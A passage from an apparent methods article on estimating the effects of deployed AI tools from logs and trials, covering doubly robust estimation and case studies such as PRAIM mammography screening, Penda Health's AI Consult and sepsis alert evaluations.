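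For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft turned the feature on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices whose users had not already turned it on. In a second sample of 445,286 devices over the same two weeks, the users of 4.5% had turned the feature on themselves. The log records how much each device was used, its user's past engagement, and its region, manufacturer and specifications. Of the devices whose users chose the feature, 69% were in the "highly engaged" category, compared with 45% of the others.

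The study has two outcomes. One is a general measure of performance that the feature was not meant to change, and the other is a yes-or-no outcome that it was meant to change. On the general measure, the doubly robust estimate came very close to the experiment:

| Estimated effect on general performance | All devices | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Users chose, plain comparison | 1.21 | 0.55 |
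| Users chose, doubly robust | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Experiment, plain comparison | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Experiment, doubly robust | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The unadjusted comparison overstated the effect about sixfold without trimming, which means dropping devices that were very unlikely to have the feature. Adjusting for the recorded covariates removed nearly all of the excess.

The match is only limited evidence against bias, because the two trimmed estimates have standard errors of 0.056 and 0.077. If the samples are independent, the test could not reliably detect a bias smaller than about 0.19, which is almost as large as the effect.

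The experiment's result also depends on adjustment, which halved the unadjusted difference from 0.43 to 0.21. In a properly randomised experiment of this size, adjustment should change little. But 49.5% of the devices that Microsoft treated were highly engaged, compared with 44.9% of the controls, and with about 11,500 treated devices, chance would rarely produce a difference above one percentage point. Something other than chance probably affected which devices ended up with the feature, although Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced because nearly all the differences are below a tenth of a standard deviation, a common rule of thumb. The benchmark therefore relies on the same covariates as the estimate it is supposed to test, and a factor missing from the log could bias both.

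### Trimming and tuning

Trimming removed every device with an estimated chance of adoption below 2.6%. An adopter just above that cutoff still has a weight of about 38. Young and Dillon followed a rule that sets the cutoff to minimise the estimate's variance. Here the rule dropped 32% of the devices but only 8% of the adopters.

After trimming, the confidence intervals from all five methods tested, including plain linear regression, contained the experimental result. Without trimming, all five estimates were somewhat too high, and only the doubly robust interval contained the experimental result. However, the trimmed estimates don't apply to devices whose users would almost never turn the feature on.

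A hospital estimating the value of an alert rule already in use has less need to trim in this way, because a very low chance of an alert causes no problem for an estimate of the effect on alerted patients only. The Windows data are consistent with this, since the doubly robust estimate of the effect on adopters was 0.18 without trimming, and the experiment gave 0.19 for the devices that Microsoft treated.

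The choice of models mattered more than the choice of estimator. Young and Dillon ran the doubly robust estimator with nine kinds of model, tuned and untuned. Tuning means choosing the settings that limit how closely a flexible model follows its training data, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, by checking how well the model predicts held-out data, which it was not fitted on. The better the models predicted adoption and performance in held-out data, the closer the estimate generally was to the experiment's result. The worst-fitting models produced estimates no better than a plain comparison.

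An untuned random forest did far worse, giving an effect of −55 with a standard error of 84, when the experimental effect was 0.21. Young and Dillon attribute this to unstable weights. Ordinary linear and logistic regression predicted better than the untuned forest, so flexible models may do worse than simple ones if they are not tuned. Tuning was not always necessary, because one kind of boosted decision tree did nearly as well with its default settings.

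Cross-fitting adds some randomness to the estimate, which depends on how the software divides the data. Young and Dillon averaged 50 runs of each model to reduce that randomness. The variation between runs was considerably smaller than the ordinary standard error, so averaging is useful but less important than tuning.

They also applied the same procedure to the oldest benchmark of this kind, which Robert LaLonde introduced in 1986. It combines people from a randomised job-training experiment with untrained people from two national surveys. The experiment found that training raised earnings by about $1,760. With one survey as the comparison group, the four estimates ranged from about $1,100 to $2,400. With the other, matching on propensity scores gave about −$1,300, while the doubly robust estimate and two others were near $1,000 with wide intervals. Few people in the surveys resembled the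 trainees, a problem that trimming cannot solve.

### The outcome that the methods missed

The same procedure failed on the targeted outcome. The doubly robust estimate was a 54% decline in the probability of the outcome, while the experiment showed a 43% decline. All five methods were wrong by a wide margin, and their results barely differed from a plain comparison. The devices, trimming and propensity scores were the same as before, so they do not explain why one estimate succeeded and the other failed.

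Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. The log contains a standard set of characteristics that the product team uses in many analyses, and these may include the causes of general performance but not those of this particular outcome. Among devices with the feature, their best model could hardly predict the targeted outcome, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They recommend treating such a poor fit as a warning, but it is a weak one, since unrecorded causes of an outcome bias the estimate only if they are also related to the treatment. The recorded covariates explained just 13% of the variation in general performance, yet the estimate for that outcome was close to the experiment's.

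The raw frequencies suggest another possible explanation:

| Devices with the targeted outcome | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Users chose | 45.4% | 98.6% |
| Experiment | 60.1% | 98.6% |

The samples differ only among devices with the feature. Adopters may have had a lower rate even without it. For the feature to have lowered their rate by 38.5 points, as in the experiment, their rate without it would have to have been 83.9%. About one in six adopters would then have lacked the outcome even without the feature, compared with one in seventy of the other devices.

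Adopters may instead have responded more strongly to the feature than other users. They could have chosen it because it suited how they used their devices, and some may have had it for longer than the experiment's two weeks, since it had been available for months. The log-based estimate could then be roughly right for adopters and wrong only for other users. The experiment cannot test this because it excluded everyone who had already adopted the feature.

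The estimated value of a deployed alert rule is wrong if an unrecorded input means that alerted patients were sicker to begin with, because the rule's value depends on what would have happened to those patients without an alert. If the input means only that they benefit more from an alert, the estimate is right but would not apply to patients the rule does not flag.

The observational data were more useful for ranking. Young and Dillon divided the devices into groups and estimated the effect in each. The groups ranked in the same order in both samples, but the effect sizes differed. In the most affected group, the effect was −0.46 in the experiment and −0.56 in the observational data. In the least affected group, the figures were −0.23 and −0.41. The error was nearly twice as large in the least affected group, so subtracting a constant would not correct it.

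### Why the sensitivity check passed

The usual sensitivity check calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce an estimated effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, it would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome. For general performance, 1.3% would be enough. The estimate for the targeted outcome therefore looked much more robust, even though it was wrong and the estimate for general performance matched the experiment.

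It did so because the two effects differ greatly in size. The feature changed general performance by about 0.03 standard deviations, so a weak confounder could cancel the estimated effect. It changed the targeted outcome by 3.6 standard deviations, and the observational estimate was 4.5. No plausible confounder could produce the whole estimate, but the check did not test whether one could produce the excess of 0.9, a fifth of the estimate.

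Young and Dillon also calculated how much the targeted estimate would change if the log lacked a factor as strong as total device usage, the strongest recorded confounder for general performance. It would move from about −0.53 to −0.52. The actual error was about ten times larger than that change, so even the strongest recorded confounder was a poor guide to what was missing.

They suggest testing estimates against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the treatment's cost. If a hospital would keep an alert only if it prevented at least ten deaths a year, and the estimate from the log is twelve, a confounder that reduced the estimate to nine would change the decision, even if no plausible confounder could reduce it to zero.

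### Randomising what a judge sees

Experiments on AI advice can randomise either which cases people see the advice in or which people have access to it. The Dane County trial randomised cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half of them.

The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. Here A = 1 means the judge saw the recommendation, whichever it was. Randomising whether the judge sees it creates overlap, which the fixed formula could not do.

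The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues left out later arrests to reduce the chance that one case's assignment affected another. The counts in an earlier version of the article by Ben-Michael and colleagues show how the judge responded:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, where the algorithm recommended it | 43% | 52% |
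| Cash bail, where the algorithm recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions moved towards the algorithm's recommendations, becoming stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the changes nearly cancelled out. An evaluation based only on the overall bail rate would have found almost no effect on decisions.

### Outcomes that exist only for released people

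To measure whether the judge's decisions improved, the analyst has to know which of them were mistakes. One kind of mistake is releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. The other is imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it, which nobody can observe directly because that release never happened. This is known as the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes are in the data and may depend on things only the judge noticed.

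Randomisation gets around much of the problem. Suppose that each half of a trial has 1,000 cases:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not arrested | 600 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many people in each half would have avoided arrest if released, but the number should be the same in both because people were assigned to the halves at random. If 30 fewer of these people were released when the judge saw the recommendation, 30 more of them had to post cash bail. Showing the recommendation would then have prevented 20 mistaken releases and caused 30 unnecessary bail decisions, a net increase of 10 mistakes. The analyst can calculate this change without knowing the total number of mistakes in either half.

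Ben-Michael and colleagues turn this argument into an outcome that an AIPW estimator can use. Let ℓ be the cost of unnecessary bail relative to a mistaken release. Each case then has a value W:

- W = 1 if the judge released the person and a new arrest followed.
- W = −ℓ if the judge released the person and no arrest followed.
- W = 0 if the judge imposed cash bail.

The difference in average W between the two halves is the change in the total loss from mistakes. With ℓ = 1, the difference in the invented trial is −0.44 − (−0.45) = +0.01, which matches the 10 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases.

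The trial's design sets the propensity score at 0.5 for every case. The researchers use W as the outcome in the AIPW formula and 0.5 in place of the estimated propensity score, so a bad outcome model cannot bias the estimate. The model serves only to reduce random variation, for example if one half happens to include more people with long criminal records. What the judge noticed about an arrestee cannot bias the estimate either, because it could not affect whether the recommendation appeared. An estimate of the effect of cash bail itself would lack this protection, because what the judge noticed could affect the bail decision.

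Showing the recommendation did not significantly reduce either kind of mistake, and it did not significantly improve accuracy for men, women, white arrestees or non-white arrestees when each group was analysed separately. The only outcome these results cover is new crimes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration based on interim data. They also looked for a rule that would show the recommendation only where it helped. The best rule they found would show it only for arrestees with high scores and a flag for violence, and would lower the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point.

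The trial provides less evidence about what would happen if the algorithm decided alone, because no case was decided that way. The outcome under release is known when the judge released someone despite the algorithm recommending bail, but it is missing when the judge imposed bail and the algorithm recommended release. That second kind of disagreement occurred in 89 of the 943 unassisted cases. Each one could count for or against the algorithm, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Even so, the range shows that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. They found the same when they gave the facts to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide.

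### Which patient gets the ambulance

A Swedish trial used a similar design and found a small benefit. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. When a dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, the software calculated a risk score for each. In a random half of these situations, it showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest score, and in the others it hid the result.

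A dispatcher's decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who later turned out to have the worst vital signs. Ambulance or emergency staff could usually measure these for every patient, so there was no selective-labels problem like the one in Dane County. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the score and 62.5% without it. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. The trial ended with 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500.

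The model used 2,367 inputs, 1,432 of which were words or pairs of words from free-text notes. A log without the notes would lack much of what determined the scores. That would be a serious problem for an observational estimate, but it does not bias the trial's comparison, because a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the result. Spangler and colleagues expected some dispatchers to press the button again if the score stayed hidden, so the software kept repeated requests about the same patients in the same arm. Otherwise, whether dispatchers saw a score would have depended partly on how much they wanted one.

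### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health is a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most patients. Its AI Consult software sends the visit notes to the language model GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes certain fields. A green response means no concerns, a yellow one is optional to read, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

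*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a rollout in which Penda randomised clinicians, not visits. Half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics received access to the software. After some departures, 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits between January and April 2025, and 49 without access handled 18,990. The software also ran for the second group, but logged its responses without displaying them. The researchers could therefore see which of that group's visits would have produced a warning, which an ordinary deployment log does not record for clinicians working without the tool.

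A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with access made fewer errors in all four areas:

| Type of error | Reduction with access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Investigations | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
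| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

As with sepsis alerts, comparing visits by the colour of the software's response would be misleading. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the software's last response on treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. But among visits with at least one red response on treatment, clinicians who could see it made 18% fewer treatment errors than clinicians who could not. This comparison is not fully randomised, because access to the tool also changed how many visits produced a red response.

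That change came from clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the software could flag them. In the group with access, the share of visits whose first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Because Penda randomised clinicians, its comparison includes this benefit. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so anything the judge learned from it would have affected both halves of the trial and would not have shown up in the comparison.

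The effect also includes the support that Penda gave clinicians alongside the software. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then coached the clinicians who had access, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to encourage them and told each one how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The 13% reduction came after this campaign, so a clinic that installed the software without similar support might see a smaller effect.

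The physicians also based their ratings on notes, without seeing the patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more complete notes. This could improve the ratings even where care did not change. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

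### The follow-up trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI support improved patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed patients seen between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

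The unadjusted percentages slightly favour the control group, but the result adjusted for clinic and clinician favours the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The results probably differ because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to each group. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. Randomising about a hundred clinicians does not guarantee that thousands of patients are evenly distributed. If the data had not recorded the clinic, the estimate would probably have favoured the control group. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result is statistically significant, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

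The notes improved again, with reviewers more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group (odds ratios of about 1.7 for both). But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. An observational study that used only ratings of notes could estimate the effect on those ratings perfectly and still give the wrong impression of what the AI does for patients.

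### A log from before the randomisation

The Windows study was informative because it included a parallel group that received the same intervention without randomisation. None of these experiments on AI advice has such a group, so although they estimate the effect of advice well, we cannot use them to measure the error in a log-based estimate.

Penda has some of the data for such a test. In 2024, it used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used this version in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September. Use varied widely between clinics. In July it was 29% at Zimmerman and 54% at Kawangware.

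An analyst could use this log to compare consultations with and without the tool, adjusting for clinic, age, symptoms and anything else on record. The most obvious unrecorded input is the clinician's doubt about the case. If clinicians used the tool when a case puzzled them, assisted patients would have been harder to treat than unassisted patients with similar records, and the tool would look worse than it was. The tool would look better than it was if the most diligent clinicians used it most.

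The published studies of this period address other questions. Clinicians used the tool in all 1,469 consultations examined in the safety review, so it has no unassisted group. Reviewers judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and that the clinician's final notes reflected that advice in 67 of those cases. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined usage data from all consultations between February and October 2024 with interviews to study uptake and what influenced it. Its findings could help an analyst decide which reasons for using the tool a log would have to record.

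Even a careful comparison with the 2025 trial would be hard to interpret, because the later version of the software ran automatically and interrupted clinicians only when it found a serious problem. If the two estimates differed, the cause could be confounding in the log or the change in the software. Microsoft avoided this problem by offering the same feature to both groups in the same two weeks.

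## Observational studies of deployed medical AI

Most hospitals cannot run an experiment alongside routine use of an AI system, so much of the evidence on medical AI in practice comes from non-randomised comparisons. One of the largest, a German mammography study, has an unusual advantage because the software stored a prediction for every patient, including those whose radiologists did not use it.

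### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests.

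The software, Vara MG, tags the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert marks the region of concern and prompts a second look.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one. A woman was in the treatment group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted a report through the AI viewer. This group included 260,739 women, and for 152,970 of them only one radiologist did so. The treatment is therefore close to "recommendation shown", except that radiologists chose whether to see it.

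The data include the AI's prediction, the radiologists who read each examination, the woman's age, breast density and screening round, and whether she was recalled, had a biopsy or was diagnosed with cancer. They do not include the image features that led to the prediction.

### Sorting by tag

While the study was still collecting data, radiologists mentioned in feedback sessions that their choice of viewer sometimes depended on the tag. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because annotations made in different viewers did not display well together at consensus conferences, and because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images at once.

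As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Almost all the cancers were among the other examinations:

| | AI viewer | No AI viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal: examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Tagged normal: cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Not tagged normal: examinations | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Not tagged normal: cancers found | 1,659 | 1,177 |

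Overall, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 6.0 when they did not, an increase of 8%. Among examinations not tagged normal, they found 15.7 per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without it, an increase of 25%. The overall comparison understates the difference because the AI group contains more women who were unlikely to have cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and replaced their original analysis plan. They simulated data with the same kind of sorting, tried several methods on it, and chose the only one that was both unbiased and likely to detect a real effect. It adjusts for the tag and for the "reader set", the particular combination of radiologists who read the examination. The middle row below, calculated from the published counts, adjusts for the tag alone:

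| Adjustment | Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Change | Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 and 6.0 | +8% | 44.5 and 38.4 | +16% |
| Tag only | 6.9 and 5.6 | +23% | 46.6 and 36.4 | +28% |
| Tag and reader set | 6.7 and 5.7 | +17.6% | 37.4 and 38.3 | −2.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the final increase in detection runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The tag made a large difference to this result, but the reader set made more difference to the recall result. Radiologists who favoured the AI viewer apparently tended to recall more women even without it. The study reported more cancers found with no increase in recalls, but if the data had not identified the readers, the estimate would have been a large rise in recalls due to AI.

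### Overlap weighting

Some reader sets almost always used the AI viewer and others hardly ever did, so some ordinary inverse-probability weights would have been very large. Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weighting, which gives an examination read with AI a weight of 1 − ê and one read without it a weight of ê, where ê is the estimated probability that the examination was read with AI. These weights cannot exceed 1.

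Take an invented pair of radiologists who read 1,000 examinations, 600 of them tagged normal. They use the AI viewer for 90% of the tagged examinations and 30% of the others:

| | With AI | Weight | Weighted total | Without AI | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 540 | 0.1 | 54 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Not tagged normal | 120 | 0.7 | 84 | 280 | 0.3 | 84 |

Suppose that only the untagged examinations contain cancers, and that the radiologists find 15 per 1,000 of these with AI and 12.5 without it. The unweighted detection rates across all examinations are then 2.7 per 1,000 with AI and 10.3 without, so AI appears to greatly reduce detection. After weighting, the rates are 9.1 and 7.6, which gives the correct increase of 20%.

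Overlap weighting also changes which women the result applies to. In the example, untagged examinations make up 40% of the total but 61% of the weighted total. In PRAIM, only 325 of the 547 reader sets contributed examinations to both groups. The other 222 provide no comparison and have essentially no weight, so the estimate is largely uninformative about radiologists who always or never used the AI.

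PRAIM used weighting without an outcome model, so its main estimate is not doubly robust. Adding an outcome model with the same two covariates would probably have changed the estimate little, because the weights already balance both exactly. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they compared examinations within each combination of tag and reader set, and when they used inverse-probability weights after trimming. Adding age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left the estimate at 17.6%. These checks make a badly fitted propensity model an unlikely explanation for the result, but they all rely on recorded covariates.

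### Whether a yes-or-no tag is enough

Adjusting for the tag works without any image data if the tag was the only thing about a mammogram that affected the choice of viewer. The reasoning is the same as for a logged risk score. If radiologists chose from the worklist, they had seen the tag but not the images, so it doesn't matter which features led the software to apply the tag.

But the study classified each examination as AI-supported or not by the viewer in which a radiologist submitted the report, and radiologists may have changed viewers after looking at the images. Their two practical reasons for switching apply to any image that looks suspicious to a radiologist, tagged or not. If they moved such cases to the usual viewer, the control group gained cancers for a reason that the tag does not capture, and the study understates the AI's benefit.

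The AI may also have given the control group some help. Radiologists who sorted by tag knew that the remaining examinations had no tag, and they may have read those more carefully. That would also make the measured effect too small.

Time is another possible confounder. The software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models, and radiologists were still learning to use it. The propensity model did not include the date, so if use of the AI viewer and detection rates both changed over the 20 months for other reasons, the adjustment would not correct for it.

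### Two placebo tests

A placebo test repeats an analysis with something that cannot have had an effect, so any effect it finds must come from bias or chance. Eisemann and colleagues replaced the real treatment with a fake one while keeping their model's assumptions. They estimated an effect of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%) and concluded that no confounding remained.

That conclusion is too strong. The interval is almost as wide as the one around the main result, so the test could easily miss a bias that matters. The true increase would be about 5%, not 17.6%, if the analysis exaggerated detection by 11.6%, and about 31% if it understated detection by 9.9%.

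The fake treatment also kept the assumption that the choice of viewer depended on the tag and the reader set. Such a test can show whether the weights remove confounding from these two factors. It cannot detect a third factor, such as a shadow that a radiologist noticed, because that factor is not connected to the fake treatment. The simulation that Eisemann and colleagues used to choose their method has the same limit.

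Another kind of placebo test keeps the real treatment but replaces the outcome with one the treatment could not have affected. The safety-net flag in PRAIM's data is a good candidate because the software computed it before the radiologists chose a viewer. If the tag captured everything relevant about the images, the flag should be equally common in both groups among examinations not tagged normal.

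The flag was more common in the AI group. Assuming that no examination had both labels, it applied to 3.7% of the untagged examinations in that group (3,959 of 105,848) and 3.3% in the control group (3,140 of 93,915). The gap is nearly five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference also runs in the opposite direction from the switching described above, because the AI group had more of the most suspicious images.

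If a quarter of the flagged women had cancer, this imbalance would account for about 0.4 of the 1.3 extra cancers per 1,000 that remain after adjusting for the tag alone. Adjusting for the reader set may remove much of the gap, because sites differed in the women they screened. The published counts are not broken down by reader set, so they cannot settle the question. The direct test would be to add the flag, or the models' 0-to-1 score, to the propensity model and see whether the 17.6% changes.

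Other evidence of a benefit does not depend on the weights. In the AI group, radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts after first judging the examinations unsuspicious, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the weighted estimate of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The second radiologist might have caught some of them, so 204 is better read as an upper limit on the number of extra cancers found because of the safety net.

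Eisemann and colleagues report that MASAI, a randomised trial of a different system, found a similar increase in detection of 20%, with an interval from about zero to 50%. In MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so the result only modestly supports PRAIM's figure.

### Cancers that the log does not show

PRAIM's outcome is cancer detected at screening, so a cancer that both radiologists missed counts as a healthy result until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screening. This matters because the normal tag could lead radiologists to look less carefully.

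*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI had missed something. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. PRAIM's counts are consistent with this. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's detection rate. These numbers are small and unadjusted, and the possible loss of 16 detections is much smaller than the safety net's possible gain of 204.

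More detection is not necessarily better, either. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%. *AI for reading screening mammograms* argues that studies should stop using overall detection as their main outcome. It recommends counting large or advanced cancers, and interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

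Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years. The last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023, but no interval-cancer results appear to have been published by late 2026. Without them, even an unconfounded estimate would not show how many women benefited. No formal critique of PRAIM's statistical analysis appears to have been published by then either.

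Eisemann and colleagues also used PRAIM's data to evaluate a rule that no site followed, in which examinations tagged normal go unread. Radiologists had read all of these examinations, so the recalls and cancers that came from them could be subtracted. The estimated increase in detection was still 16.7%, and recalls fell by 15%. This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they do now, even though cancer would be more than twice as common in their worklists.

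### Clinicians who responded within three hours

The TREWS sepsis system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The study analysed only patients who had an alert, and the treatment was a clinician's confirmation of that alert within three hours. After the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. The absolute and relative reductions together imply mortality of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

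*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the 2026 systematic review, rates this study at serious risk of bias because prompt confirmation is confounded. It names three likely influences on how fast a clinician responds: the course of the illness, how clear the diagnosis is, and staffing. A well-staffed ward can confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in many other ways. Staffing is the hardest of the three to account for using patient records, because two patients with identical charts can differ in how many nurses were on duty.

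A clinician may also have suspected sepsis before the alert appeared. That clinician would confirm the alert quickly, and would have given antibiotics quickly without it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives figures that suggest how often alerts follow suspicion in another widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The TREWS analysis included only patients whose alert came before antibiotics, but some of their clinicians may already have suspected sepsis.

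A doubly robust estimator would not solve this, because staffing and prior suspicion would be missing from both the treatment model and the outcome model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless calls the study a "prospective multisite trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

### Before and after launch

The COMPOSER study avoids the problem of who responds, because its treatment is the tool's availability to the whole emergency department. Its weakness is that Boussina and colleagues had to forecast what mortality would have been without the tool. Their time-series model included patients' age, sex, other illnesses, severity and COVID-19 status, plus the season, the site and how busy the departments were. The study used neither propensity scores nor weights, so its estimate depends entirely on one outcome model.

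Mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% before launch and 9.5% afterwards, a drop of 0.8 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. The reported reduction is larger, at 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), because it is measured against the model's forecast that mortality would rise to 11.4%. That forecast rise accounts for 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit.

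The forecast may be right, since the tool launched in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model used monthly averages, so it had about 23 data points from before launch, covering one full winter and part of another, both during the pandemic. Age, severity, lactate and other illnesses were almost the same before and after launch, so a sicker mix of patients does not obviously explain the predicted rise.

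The alert could also have changed which patients the study counted. To qualify as septic, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both. If physicians began to treat milder infections as sepsis, mortality among "septic" patients would fall even if nobody's outcome changed. The departments had about 7.2 qualifying patients a day before launch and 7.9 afterwards, while deaths stayed at roughly three every four days. Winter could account for the extra patients, and median severity did not change, which makes a large shift towards milder cases less likely.

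Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same period, because all their emergency departments used the tool. They say no other quality-improvement project ran at the same time. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although compliance with the standard sepsis treatment improved at both. The 2026 review rates the study at moderate risk of bias because some other change during the launch could explain the result.

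A similar study in Toronto did have a concurrent comparison group. It evaluated CHARTwatch, which monitors patients on a general medicine ward and alerts staff to those at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction in unexpected deaths after the hospital introduced the tool. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* by Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), the researchers reached that figure by using overlap weights to make 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after launch comparable, then fitting a weighted regression, which gave a risk ratio of 0.74.

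Here the propensity score is the probability that an admission with certain recorded characteristics came after the launch. The admission date alone determined treatment, since every patient before the launch was untreated and every patient after it had the tool. If the model included the date, the groups would have no overlap. Leaving it out makes them look comparable, but the weights balance only the mix of patients, not anything else that changed at the hospital between the two periods.

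The researchers therefore also compared the change on the general medicine ward with the change on specialty wards that did not have the tool, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any trend that affected both kinds of ward equally. The risk ratio for death was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.24). This estimate is close to the headline figure, but it is also compatible with no effect or a moderate increase in deaths.

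### Comparing sites at different stages of a rollout

A staggered launch provides a better comparison. The 2026 review describes a study by Escobar and colleagues of the Advance Alert Monitor, which calculates patients' risk of deterioration every hour. Remote nurses review the scores and contact the hospital's rapid response team if necessary. The system went live at 19 hospitals at different times, and the researchers could identify patients who reached the alert threshold even at hospitals where it was not yet running. The study included 15,487 such stays with the programme and 28,462 without it.

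This comparison measures the effect on alerted patients, which is needed to value a deployed rule. The fixed threshold does not prevent the comparison, because the launch schedule, rather than an unrecorded input, determined which high-scoring patients had an alert. The unalerted patients were in hospitals without the programme, so false reassurance from the absence of an alert could not have affected them.

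After regression adjustment for demographics, severity and other illnesses, the risk of death within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the programme (risk ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The review rates the study at moderate risk of bias because hospitals with better computer systems or better-staffed response teams might have gone live first. With only 19 hospitals, a few unusual ones could skew the result, however many patients they treated.

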